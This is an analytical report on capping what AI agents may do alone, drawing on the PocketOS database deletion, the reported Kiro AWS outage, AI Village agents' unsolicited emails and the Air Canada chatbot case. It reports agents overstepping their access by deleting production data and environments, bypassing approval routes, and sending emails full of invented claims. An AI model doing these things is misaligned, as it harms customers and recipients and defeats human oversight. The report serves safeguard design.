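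Much of this harm came from not knowing that a copy existed, since a copy nobody knows about is little help in deciding how to respond. If Railway had confirmed on Friday evening that it could restore everything by Monday, PocketOS could have asked its customers to write down new rentals and wait. Reporters also had to treat the loss as final. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, wrote that the permanent loss was limited to the three months since the old backup. That was reasonable given what Crane knew when he posted, but the recovery proved it wrong.

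### What a 48-hour delay makes reversible

Railway's remedy is to wait 48 hours before erasing a deleted volume's data. When someone deletes a volume, Railway freezes it and emails the workspace's administrators a restoration link. Clicking the link cancels the deletion and returns the volume to its original state.

This would probably have turned the PocketOS deletion into a brief interruption. Crane noticed quickly, so he would have had almost the full 48 hours to click the link. PocketOS would still have lost service until he did, because a frozen volume can't run a database normally.

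Unlike asking a person to approve each deletion, the delay interrupts nobody when the deletion is correct, so it avoids approval fatigue. It also applies at the API, so it protects data even if an agent finds a powerful token and ignores its instructions. Railway had already built safer routes for agents, including a chat assistant that prepares destructive changes for a person to review, but Abdelwahab acknowledges that the PocketOS agent bypassed such protections by going directly to the API.

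The deletion window is also hard to get around. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, alfer-svg (2026) asked Railway to remove an old volume immediately. Railway replied automatically that the window "cannot be shortened" and that staff could not speed up the deletion. An agent with a stolen token therefore couldn't shorten the window just by asking.

But a delay is weaker than an approval rule when nobody responds. A well-designed approval system blocks any action that nobody has approved. Under Railway's rule, an agent's deletion of a volume goes through unless someone notices the mistake, finds out how to cancel and does so, all within 48 hours.

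### Where the delay fails

The most obvious failure is that nobody notices the error in time. If an agent deletes a rarely used database at 4 p.m. on a Friday, the window closes at 4 p.m. on Sunday. Unless an administrator reads the email over the weekend, staff who return at 9 a.m. on Monday are 17 hours too late. Months can pass before anyone notices the loss of an archive. In *Postgres and Redis volumes deleted from an active project*, santiago-restrepo (2026) describes returning in August to a project that had been idle since about February and finding both its volumes gone. Railway had removed them after the subscription lapsed, and no copy remained. No agent was involved, but an agent's mistake in such a project could go unnoticed for just as long.

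People can also notice a deletion in time and still fail to recover the data. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, posted to the forum in July, an anonymous customer (2026) described accidentally deleting a volume and trying to reattach it to a service while the data still existed. The system reported success, but the files remained inaccessible. The customer did not know that the correct method was to click the emailed link, and the data were lost. The volume held only development data, but a company could have lost its production database through the same confusion.

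The opposite problem is a deletion that continues after everyone believes it has stopped. In *cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume*, the customer egartei5 had accidentally deleted a database service, recreated it and reattached the old volume. The website was working, but Railway still had the volume scheduled for permanent deletion, and the customer had to use the emailed link to cancel it.

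The API's responses can add to the confusion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon received confirmation that a volume was deleted, saw it still on the list and concluded that the command had failed. The volume was in its 48-hour window, which the customer learned only after five attempts. This misunderstanding wastes some of a person's time, but an agent might do more damage because it could keep looking for a stronger command, much as the PocketOS agent responded to an obstacle by deleting a volume. If the API replied "queued for deletion, retained for 48 hours", both people and agents would know the volume's status.

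An outage can shorten the time a customer has to cancel a deletion. daily.dev (2026), summarising Railway's report on a later incident, describes an outage of about eight hours on 19 May that took down both the dashboard and the API. If the restoration link depends on the same systems, a customer whose 48-hour cancellation window ended with that outage would have had only about 40 hours to cancel.

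Some deletions should be immediate or at least final. A customer might ask a company to erase their medical history, and the company's agent might delete the volume that contains it. Under Railway's rule, the data survive for two more days, and anyone with the restoration link can bring them back. Two days may be tolerable for an ordinary request, provided the company doesn't tell the customer the data are already gone. The delay is more serious if an intruder has broken into the company's account, because the company might want to destroy sensitive files before the intruder copies them. A longer window would catch more mistakes but make both problems worse.

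The window also has a smaller practical drawback. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer on Railway's free plan deleted a service but could not install a new version because the old volume still counted towards the account's storage limit. The reply was that customers could not force the deletion to finish early.

A delay has to come before the harmful effect to prevent it. This is possible with deletion because a system can keep the old data after accepting the command. But if an agent emails a copy of a database to a stranger and then deletes the original, the restoration link brings back the original and does not remove the stranger's copy. Holding the email for an hour before sending it could help, because nobody outside the company would have seen it yet.

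An agent could also cause harm by making many deletions that each look correct. If it deletes 40 volumes over a weekend, each is recoverable for 48 hours, but someone has to work out which ones matter before their 48 hours run out. A company could add a cumulative limit, such as requiring approval once three volumes are awaiting permanent deletion, to keep the number small enough for a person to check.

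### Damage inside the database

Railway has a different tool for commands such as `DROP SCHEMA`, which change the data but leave the volume in place. Its *Point-in-Time Recovery* describes a continuous archive of database changes. If an agent deletes a table at 10:00, the customer can restore the database's 9:59 state to a second database and copy the table back. Railway lists the feature for Postgres among its updates of 15 May, three weeks after the PocketOS deletion. The archive goes back about four weeks, so customers can undo many mistakes that they discover too late for a 48-hour window.

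Customers have to switch on the backup feature beforehand, since it cannot recover anything from before its first backup. Restoring a backup also takes more work than cancelling a deletion. If a table is deleted on Monday and nobody notices until Wednesday, the live database has two days of new bookings and the restored one has the missing table, so somebody has to combine them. In September, a customer in *Volume data loss* whose tables were empty, and who had never set up any backups, still got an automated reply that no automatic snapshots or archive were available to restore the data.

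Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026) announced in September that people and agents could control this recovery system with typed commands. An agent that damages a database could help repair it, and a failed repair would leave the original untouched because the restored version is a separate database. But the same commands can also switch the archive off. For a single database, Railway's standard procedure for doing this also deletes the existing archive, though only after someone reviews and applies the change. A company that lets an agent act alone because its actions are recoverable should therefore require a human decision before the agent disables recovery, even though disabling it doesn't immediately delete any customer's records.

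### Checking recovery before the agent acts

A company could let its agents delete data without approval only when it has already shown that it can get the data back. Railway's guide to Postgres backups suggests testing this by restoring a copy into an empty database and recording how long the restore takes and how old the copy is. Suppose a company exports its database every night at 3 a.m. and needs two hours to restore it. If an agent deletes the database at 3 p.m., the company will lose 12 hours of bookings and two hours of service. It can estimate that loss before giving the agent permission, and require approval if the loss is too large.

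The copy must also be somewhere the agent cannot reach. Railway's guide suggests exporting the database to separate storage, either on Railway or with another provider. A token with access to the whole account, such as the one the PocketOS agent found, might also let an agent delete a copy held on Railway. A copy held with another provider would survive that, as long as the agent had no way to find the password.

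Such a test needs repeating when the provider changes its rules, and the provider's documentation may be out of date. An August copy of Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* still described `volumeDelete` as permanently deleting the volume and all its data, more than three months after Railway introduced the 48-hour window. A company that relied on that page would ask for approval more often than it needed to. Relying on Railway's page about volumes in April would have been more dangerous, because that page described a 48-hour window that didn't yet apply to the API. Any grade for the command, such as Waghmare and Sufi's classes R0 to R4, would need to specify the provider, the route and the date on which someone last restored the data.

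## The Kiro outage: changes to live infrastructure

An agent can do lasting harm by interrupting a service that customers use, even if it destroys no data. In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, a tool that shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending, stopped working normally in one AWS region (a separate group of data centres) in mainland China. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) notes that no public report gives the exact day.

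The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, had caused the interruption. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the machines and settings the service ran on, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon employees also described a second outage involving another of the company's coding tools, Amazon Q Developer.

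### Amazon's reply

Amazon answered that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption was brief and extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, with no effect on computing, storage, databases or AI services, and that it had received no customer inquiries. It added that the same misconfigured role (a set of permissions) could have caused the problem with any developer tool, or with a person working by hand. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* also quotes the company as saying that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that AI tools were involved by coincidence. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action.

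Amazon also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* reports that a spokesperson later said the second event took place elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon therefore accepts that there was a second outage but disputes which part of the company had it.

The public evidence that Kiro deleted anything comes from unnamed employees. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied it. Amazon's statement also gives no duration for the outage. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that AWS wrote an internal report but never published it. Amazon's account and the employees' are compatible, since an overly broad role could have allowed Kiro to delete the environment. Amazon's point about coincidence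 also has some force. Engadget reports that managers had set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro, and if most engineers use an AI tool every week, one will be present in many outages that it did not cause. But the employees claimed more specifically that the agent itself chose to delete the environment.

After the outage, AWS introduced mandatory peer review for production access. The Decoder finds this hard to reconcile with an explanation of simple user error. That criticism seems weak, because a company would sensibly add the same safeguard if a person had misused the role. In designing a ceiling on what agents may do alone, who was to blame matters less than the access, because on either account one engineer's permissions were enough to take down the service.

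### How an agent gets past a two-person rule

*Two-person approval* means that two authorised people must agree to an action before it takes effect. The Financial Times reported that AWS normally required a second person's approval for such changes, but that the engineers in both incidents did not need it. AWS treated the AI tools as extensions of their operators and gave the tools the same permissions.

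Suppose a team expects every engineer to consult a colleague before changing production, but each engineer's password is enough to make the change. The rule then depends on engineers remembering to ask. If an agent uses an engineer's password, the cloud software treats its request as a valid one from that engineer and carries it out. Kiro's default prompt goes to the engineer who started the agent, so the same person would request and approve the change. Habit is also a weak safeguard among programmers generally. In a SonarSource survey of 1,100 developers, cited by TechTarget, only 48% said they always check AI-assisted code before adding it to a project. SonarSource sells a tool for checking code.

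Software can enforce the rule instead. In a letter to the US standards agency NIST, AWS (2021) describes *pipelines*, the automated systems that test and install its engineers' changes. A pipeline blocks any change that a member of the service's team has not reviewed. But it can only block changes that pass through it, so it does not stop an agent that uses an engineer's permissions to send commands straight to the live system.

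Two-person approval constrains an agent only if no single set of credentials is enough to complete the action. The agent needs its own identity so that the software can distinguish it from the engineer directing it. The approver also has to be someone other than that engineer. If the software only checks that the author and approver are different, it can count the agent as the author and the engineer as the approver, which lets one person satisfy a two-person rule. Approval should cover the exact change and lapse if the agent revises its plan.

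Emergency access needs the same protection as the normal route, and AWS recommends controls on it that are at least as rigorous. Amazon's new safeguard, "peer review for production access", could mean that a colleague reviews each change or only the granting of access. If a colleague reviews only the granting of access, one approval could cover fifty changes by an agent.

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the organisation using the system may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The act's explanatory text, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows the person operating the system to be one of the two. The system may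 still search for matches without anyone's approval, since the rule covers only what the organisation does with the result. The rule does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The rule takes effect on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

The word "separately" matters because a second reviewer helps more when the two reviews are independent. If each reviewer misses 10% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will miss about 1%. If the second reviewer trusts the first, both will still miss 10%. The same problem arises when two engineers read only an agent's summary of a change, not the commands.

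### Verb, target and reach

A rule that bars an agent from infrastructure changes described by verbs such as "delete" would have caught the PocketOS command, but it would miss cloud commands that delete things under other names. AWS's *RebuildEnvironment* documentation says the command "deletes and recreates" all the resources of an environment. Nothing public shows that Kiro used this command. Updates can also delete things. In CloudFormation, a tool that builds infrastructure from a written template, some updates replace a resource. AWS says CloudFormation usually creates the replacement and redirects other resources to it before deleting the old one. That order can keep a service running, while deleting first leaves a gap in service. A rule based on verbs would also block harmless deletions, such as removing spare machines after a busy day.

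Companies could instead draw the line by target and bar agents from acting alone on production systems, whatever the command. They can enforce this fairly well by keeping live and test systems in separate accounts and giving agents credentials only for the test account. But the separation is often incomplete. AWS notes in its letter that its test systems typically call the production versions of services that other teams own, so a mistake in a test system could send bad requests to a live one. Production changes also vary widely, from correcting a spelling on a web page to removing every server behind it.

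Limiting the restriction to critical systems creates another problem, because it is hard to decide in advance which systems are critical. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports, citing internal documents, that Amazon placed temporary extra controls on about 335 of its most important retail systems in March 2026. A similar list at AWS might have omitted Cost Explorer, since customers can run their websites without it. AWS told NIST in 2021 that nobody can designate types of software as critical in the abstract. Its example was an ad-blocking browser extension, which could cause serious damage if it ran in the browser of someone with access to an important system.

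*Reach* is the share of machines or customers that a change affects in one step. It measures the size of a change, which a verb such as "delete" does not, and it applies equally to a deletion, an update and a faulty setting. The March outages on Amazon's retail website suggest why this is useful. Amazon said that only one of them involved AI tools, and that in that one an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. The company's systems then allowed the error "to have broader impact than it should have". A rule for agents would not have applied, because no agent made the change, but a limit on reach built into the systems could have contained the error.

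The measured size of the Cost Explorer outage depends on the denominator. The outage affected one of AWS's 39 regions, or 2.6%, but it could have affected 100% of the customers in that region. A rule limiting an agent to changing one region at a time would have allowed the reported deletion, while a cap of 10% of a region's machines per step would have stopped it.

### Changing a small share first

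In a *staged rollout*, engineers apply a change to a small share of machines, check that those machines still work, and then apply it to more. AWS starts with what it calls "one box", usually a single machine, which handles at most 10% of the requests in its area. If an alarm goes off, the pipeline automatically restores the previous version.

Suppose a service has ten machines in a region, and each handles 100 requests a minute. An agent writes a faulty setting that makes every request fail. It takes ten minutes for the alarm to go off and the old setting to be restored. If the agent changes all ten machines at once, 10,000 requests fail. If it changes one machine first, 1,000 requests fail and the other nine machines never receive the setting.

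Some faults take longer to appear, such as a program that slowly fills its memory and crashes after three hours. AWS's typical pipeline waits at least one hour after changing the first machine, so it would miss this fault and go on to change the other nine, up to a third of them at a time. But it then waits at least 12 hours before moving beyond this first group of machines, so the crash would normally appear before the change reached other regions. AWS had 24 regions when it described this process, so if the service were spread equally among them, the fault would affect about 4% of its capacity. The drawback is that a typical change takes four or five business days to reach every region.

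Engineers can rebuild an environment in stages in the same way, by replacing one machine and checking it while customers use the other nine. This doesn't work for a component that all the machines share, such as a single database or network setting. Engineers may be able to build a replacement beside it and switch over, but the switch still affects everyone.

A cap on each step also doesn't prevent a large change made in small steps. An agent that deletes one of the region's ten machines every minute never exceeds 10% in a step, but it empties the region in ten minutes. AWS's system avoids this by waiting for each new machine to pass its health checks before replacing another, which keeps at least 66% of capacity in service.

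The pressure to skip these waits is greatest when something is already broken, which is often when engineers turn to an agent. At AWS, shortening the waits requires review by some of the company's most senior engineers. AWS's pipelines also hold back new changes during an active alarm, but developers can override the hold to fix a serious problem. An agent with its operator's permissions might be able to override it too, so a company should explicitly withhold that permission.

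### The environment comes back but the hours do not

Even after a successful rebuild, the lost hours are a residual loss, as they were for PocketOS's customers. An engineer who compares the environment before and after may find the same software and settings, and by that test the deletion was reversible, but the test doesn't measure lost time.

A company that promises 99.9% uptime allows itself about 45 minutes of downtime in a 31-day month, so one 13-hour outage uses up more than 17 months' allowance. The harm to customers depended on what they needed that day. A customer who left a $500-an-hour computing job running, and who would have spotted it in Cost Explorer after the first hour, could have lost $6,000 by the time the tool returned. No customers contacted Amazon, which suggests the actual harm was small, though some may have simply waited.

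A timed rehearsal, like the restore test for databases, would help a company estimate this loss in advance. But it would measure only the rebuilding time, and a real interruption also includes the time people spend finding the problem. The Financial Times's figure does not separate the two.

### A limit for infrastructure changes

An ideal unit would combine reach and time. In the example above, losing one machine in ten for ten minutes removes as much capacity as losing the whole service for one minute, while a complete 13-hour outage removes 780 times as much. Software can count the affected machines before it carries out a command, but nobody knows in advance how long an interruption will last. The limit below therefore sets its threshold by reach and relies on automatic rollback to keep interruptions short.

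| Part of the rule | An infrastructure limit |
|---|---|
| Kind of action | Any change to production, including creating, updating, restarting or deleting a resource |
| Unit of measurement | Share of a service's capacity in one region that the change could affect |
| Threshold | 10%, with a component that every machine shares counted as 100% |
| Aggregation rule and period | Changes by all agents to the same service, across all regions, added together over any 24 hours |
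| Point of enforcement | The system that holds the production credentials, which gives agents their own identities |
| Outcome at the line | The change waits for two people, at least one of whom did not direct the agent, and lapses if they do not answer |

Because the regional shares are added together, an agent that changes 10% of a service in one region cannot change another 10% elsewhere that day. Based on the reported facts, Kiro's deletion would have counted as 100% and been held for approval. Two people might still have approved it, particularly if the agent had presented it as a routine repair. After approval, the company should still make the change in stages wherever the environment can be divided.

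The 10% threshold is more permissive than AWS's rule for code, which requires a review before a change reaches even one production machine. It suits small repairs, such as restarting a machine that has stopped responding. The threshold should be zero for a service where a single machine could expose private records or make large payments, because how far a change reaches does not measure how serious each failure is.

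Even in the middle of the night, an agent can do much of the work before it needs two people to approve a change. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes how the AWS team that runs Kiro's servers uses an agent with read-only access to its cloud accounts. After an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, the agent posted a diagnosis in less than 14 minutes, and the engineer on call decided what to do. Reads made up 96.9% of the agent's tool calls. The team is describing its own product, but its account suggests that a limit on changes would leave most of an investigation unaffected. The engineer responded with a single sentence, which is quick but relies heavily on the agent's diagnosis. The agent links each claim to the query behind it, and a second approver would help most by opening those links.

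## The AI Village emails: messages to many people

In late 2025, agents in the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, sent unsolicited emails to hundreds of people and organisations. Unlike a faulty setting, which an engineer can roll back, an email cannot be undone once someone has read it. No single email did much damage, and Sage had set no limit on the total number.

Sage started the AI Village in April 2025 to see what agents do with open-ended goals in the real world. According to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, each agent has its own computer, internet access, a Google account with email, and a group chat with the other agents. Sage gives them a goal, such as raising money for charity, and mostly lets them work on their own. About ten agents, built on models from several companies, were running by the end of the year.

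### Charities and games journalists

In October, the agents' goal was to reduce global poverty as much as possible. One agent built a website that checks which benefits a person can claim, and others promoted it by email. AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), a summary on Sage's website, says they contacted more than 50 organisations in a day and that two days later their total had reached 60 to 70 emails, some of them follow-ups with a "TODAY ONLY" deadline. In November, the agents' goal was to make a popular puzzle game, which they also promoted by email.

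Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over roughly two weeks. Most of the emails contained false statements. The agents had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person.

That last figure is uncertain. AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle* gives the agents' own count for part of the November campaign: all 60 emails to healthcare organisations arrived, and 6 of 29 to technology and gaming contacts bounced, which would make 83 deliveries from these two groups alone. But an AI model wrote that summary, and an email that does not bounce may still go unread. A limit should therefore count attempted emails, because the software cannot determine when sending whether anyone reads mail at an address.

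The false statements grew as the agents repeated them. The charity Heifer International declined to use the benefits website. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and later emails claimed that Heifer was using it. Claude Opus 4.1 had its own rejection from Heifer in its notes and still wrote that the charity had validated the tool and was deploying it globally. In the game campaign, most of the agents began accurately and started making things up after about five to ten emails, so a person who approved only the first few would have learned little about whether the later ones were accurate.

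Looking for signs of intent to deceive would not have helped much either. Tekofsky found no stated intent to lie behind these emails. A later review of 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning found 64 cases in which an agent said it intended to fabricate something and then did so.

### Thank-you notes at Christmas

On 22 December, Sage asked the agents to do as many "random acts of kindness" as they could by the end of the week, and to get confirmation that each one was appreciated. Several agents decided to send thank-you emails. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24 on the first day and Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11. By Christmas Day the running total was 157 acts, though the summary, which an AI model wrote, doesn't make clear whether that covers one agent or all of them.

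One of the Christmas emails went to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) used the experiment's public logs to reconstruct how this happened. Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a change he had made to Go's code, which reveals the author's email. It then wrote six paragraphs of praise, sent them, and confirmed that the number of emails in its Sent folder had risen from 58 to 59. The agent therefore had the running total needed to apply a cumulative limit, but no such limit was in place.

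Pike responded publicly, and furiously. Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python language, answered his own thank-you note with "Stop." Another programmer, Dan Abramov, told the agents that spamming people "is not actually a 'kindness'", and Rich Hickey, who created the language Clojure, published a sarcastic reply in Hickey, in *Thanks AI!*|

, an open letter to the companies that sell AI. The summary records one warm reply, from a chair-caning business in Canada.

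Adam Binksmith, who co-created the AI Village, gave Sage's explanation in a reply that Willison reproduces. He wrote that the agents had not emailed many people until recently, so Sage had not worked out what to do about it. Sage had given them email accounts to study real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event. He thought the emails had wasted little time, but accepted that Sage should probably have acted when the agents began writing to charities.

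On 26 December, Sage told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. The agents then began preparing contributions to other people's software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Within the hour, Sage told them not to make unrequested contributions or comments there either.

Sage later replaced the ban with an approval system. An agent must now submit the recipient and the text before it contacts a real person or posts on a site meant for people, according to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*. Sage approves the request only if the message would provide substantial value to the recipient, because the agents tended to overestimate that value or ignore it. Agents don't need approval to reply to people who wrote first or to message AI systems outside the experiment.

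### Harmless one at a time

A reviewer who saw only the email to Pike might well have approved it. It was polite, disclosed that an AI system had written it, and took perhaps a minute to read. Reading 157 such emails would take less than three hours in total, which supports Binksmith's view that little time was wasted.

But reading time leaves out most of what went wrong. A false sentence about Heifer misleads one charity if it is sent once, but repeating it in dozens of emails gives Heifer a public position it never took. Recipients also resented that no person had decided to write to them. Willison argues that a human should always decide whether to contact a stranger, even if the message is accurate.

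*Laying it on thick* (Sloan, 2026) describes a sharp rise in promotional emails that appear to come from people telling an agent to find 500 people and write each of them a customised message. If 200 project owners do this and their agents all include the same well-known writer, that writer receives 200 emails, even though each agent wrote to them only once. A limit on one principal's agents can reduce that principal's share of these emails, but it cannot stop emails from different principals adding up.

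### After someone has read it

Deleting an email from the Sent folder removes only the sender's copy. Even a system that could withdraw the email from both mailboxes would not recover forwarded copies or make the recipient forget a false claim or a private detail.

A correction compensates for a false claim, but it reaches only some of the people who need it. Suppose an agent emails a false claim to 300 people and 180 of them (60%) read it. If 60% of those readers open the correction, the other 72 go on believing the claim. The correction is also another unrequested email, so it is a poor remedy when people are complaining about getting too many.

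Sending a small first batch and waiting for reactions would do more to reveal an unwelcome message than a delay before sending, because recipients cannot object to an email they have not received. This is like a staged rollout, which tests a change on one machine first. The wait would have to be long, however, because the complaints that AI Digest records did not arrive until the fourth day of the Christmas campaign. Before then the agents had mostly heard nothing back, which they interpreted optimistically.

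### What to count

Four units are plausible. *Messages* are the easiest to count. *Distinct recipients* counts each address once, however often the agent writes to it. *Unsolicited contacts* counts every message to someone who did not ask for it. *Expected audience* estimates how many people will see the message. The table applies these units to examples with round numbers.

| Example | Messages | Distinct recipients | Unsolicited contacts | Expected audience |
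|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 emails to 50 charities | 70 | 50 | 70 | 50 or more |
| Answers to 400 customers' questions | 400 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| A newsletter to 10,000 subscribers | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | Up to 10,000 |
| One email to a discussion list with 5,000 members | 1 | 1 | 1 | Up to 5,000 |
| One public post with 20,000 views | 1 | 0 | 0 | Up to 20,000 |

A limit on messages would stop the customer service agent long before the one writing to charities. A limit on distinct recipients would have the same problem and also wouldn't count follow-ups. A limit on unsolicited contacts would come closest to addressing what annoyed people in December, but the software would need a strict definition of who asked to be contacted. Neither an automatic "we will reply in five days" nor a refusal such as Heifer's is an invitation to write again.

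None of these three units measures a public post properly. In 2024, ARC Prize, which runs a competition based on visual puzzles, reported that some of its posts on X had more than 20,000 views. If the average viewer saw such a post fewer than two times, it reached more than 10,000 people. Ten thousand emails, each sent to one person's mailbox, can reach at most 10,000 people and usually reach fewer. If only 12% were read, roughly the rate implied by a few dozen out of 300, they would reach 1,200 people.

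Expected audience covers this case but is hard to estimate. Many posts reach almost nobody. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) mentions an agent with barely ten Twitter followers. The agent should not supply the estimate. *Reduce global suffering as much as you can!* (AI Digest, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 one agent proposed publishing "translations" to reach 2.4 billion people. The pages were still in English, and the agents' measured reach at the time was about zero. Software can instead use the largest of the number of followers, the number of list members, and the views on the account's most-viewed earlier post, though sharing can still spread a post to many more people than that.

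### Several windows at once

Two existing rules on bulk email are useful models, though the figures below still need checking against the official texts. The US criminal statute on bulk commercial email, 18 U.S.C. 1037, covers deceptive methods, such as disguising where messages come from, when someone sends "multiple" messages. As usually quoted, "multiple" means more than 100 in 24 hours, 1,000 in 30 days or 10,000 in a year.

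Someone who sends 100 emails a day stays within the daily limit but exceeds the monthly limit of 1,000 on the eleventh day. Someone who sends 1,000 every 30 days stays within both limits but would send about 12,000 in a year, which exceeds the annual limit.

Google's rules for Gmail, as usually quoted, count messages only by the day. Anyone who sends about 5,000 or more a day to personal Gmail accounts has extra duties, such as providing an easy way to unsubscribe. A sender who stops at 4,900 a day could send nearly 1.8 million a year without reaching the threshold. More usefully, the rule adds up all messages from the same main domain, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by giving each department its own subdomain.

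Both sets of numbers are too high for an agent writing to strangers. The 300 emails of the autumn fall well below 1,000 in 30 days, and probably never exceeded 100 in a day. A company could keep the three windows and lower the figures:

| Part of the rule | A limit on mass communication |
|---|---|
| Kind of action | Emails, direct messages, web forms, comments and public posts |
| Unit of measurement | Unsolicited contacts, and potential audience for each message or post |
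| Threshold | More than 10 unsolicited contacts in 24 hours, 50 in 30 days or 200 in a year; or any single message or post that could reach more than 1,000 people |
| Aggregation rule and period | All the company's agents, accounts and channels together, in rolling windows, with failed deliveries included |
| Point of enforcement | The services that send the messages, outside the agents' control |
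| Outcome at the line | The message waits for a person to approve the recipients and text, and lapses without an answer |

The figures are a matter of judgement, but a threshold of ten emails a day would have stopped the Christmas campaign on its first day, when two agents alone sent 35. The audience threshold is separate because even a message to willing subscribers can spread a false statement or a private detail.

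Counting messages across channels matters because agents switch channels, as Sage's agents did when they moved from email to GitHub. An email limit would also have missed one Claude Opus agent's later activity on a small blogging site for AI agents, where it wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments, according to Tekofsky.

Enforcement is harder here than for payments. The AI Village agents mostly use Gmail's ordinary web page, so software that monitors their tool calls records only a mouse click at certain coordinates. The check has to happen in the mail service, after the click and before the message leaves. Nylas, which sells email software to developers, recommends giving every agent its own address, so that the owner can trace each message to one agent and withdraw only that agent's access. But Willison points out that an agent with an unrestricted browser could still register for a free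 email account elsewhere, so a company would also have to block other messaging sites. Binksmith describes no such block in the AI Village, where an agent whose request Sage denies is only told not to send the message.

### Newsletters and emergency alerts

Many organisations have good reasons to write to thousands of people, and requiring approval of each message would make this impractical. At 30 seconds each, checking 10,000 copies of a newsletter would take 83 hours. Because the copies are identical, an editor can instead approve the text and the list of subscribers once, in a few minutes.

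This works only if the approval lapses when the agent changes the text, the recipient list or the sending date. The agent may fill in a name or an appointment time from the company's records, but a sentence it writes separately for each person counts as new text.

Individually written emails therefore need a different check. The agent can draft the whole batch before sending anything, and a person can read a random sample. If 10% of 500 drafts contain a false claim, a random sample of 20 has about an 88% chance of including at least one of them. The first 20 drafts would be a worse sample, because the AI Village emails deteriorated as the agents went on. If one bad message could do serious harm, such as by disclosing a diagnosis, a person should read every draft.

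Emergency alerts leave less time for review, but an organisation can do most of it beforehand. A water company could approve both a warning not to drink the tap water, with the district left blank, and a list of the households in each district. When a test shows contamination, an agent fills in the district and a duty officer confirms it once for perhaps 40,000 households.

Approving the text and list in advance does not confirm that the water is contaminated, and a false alarm would reach all 40,000 households just as quickly. The duty officer should check the test result itself rather than the agent's summary of it. If the officer might be unreachable, the company can decide beforehand that a specific reading from a specific sensor will send the alert automatically. The agent would then not decide whether to send it, and people would already have chosen the trigger, the wording and the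 recipients.

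## The Air Canada chatbot and contracts made by software

A message to a single customer can cost its sender money if the customer acts on it. This happened to Air Canada in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

### What the tribunal decided

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about the airline's reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on which the airline ruled out requests after travel. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back for about C$1,640 and applied within a week. He did not get the refund, although an Air Canada employee later admitted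 that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never produced them.

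The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. The damages were meant to cover the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. The decision contains two C$10 addition errors, and the fares and taxes it lists give a difference of C$670.88.

The tribunal based its decision on *negligent misrepresentation*, a careless false statement that causes someone who reasonably relies on it to lose money. It did not find that the chatbot had made a contract or changed the airline's terms. Suppose a chatbot offers a $1,000 machine for $700, the customer accepts, and the seller withdraws before the customer has spent anything. The customer could recover nothing for misrepresentation, because relying on the offer caused no loss. If the exchange formed a contract, the customer could claim the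 $300 saving.

The decision also carries little weight as a precedent. In a message to other scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the law academic Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) notes that the decision created no new law and does not bind English courts, but says they would probably reason similarly.

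### Later rulings

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, also rejected the argument that a company's chatbot is a third party. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) describes its judgment of 12 May 2026 against a cosmetic surgery clinic whose chatbot had said that the two managing directors held specialist titles they did not have. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, but the court found that the clinic had enough control over it, because the clinic had responded to a complaint by adding a filter that stopped the false answers. The judgment was still open to appeal, and it concerned misleading advertising rather than a promise.

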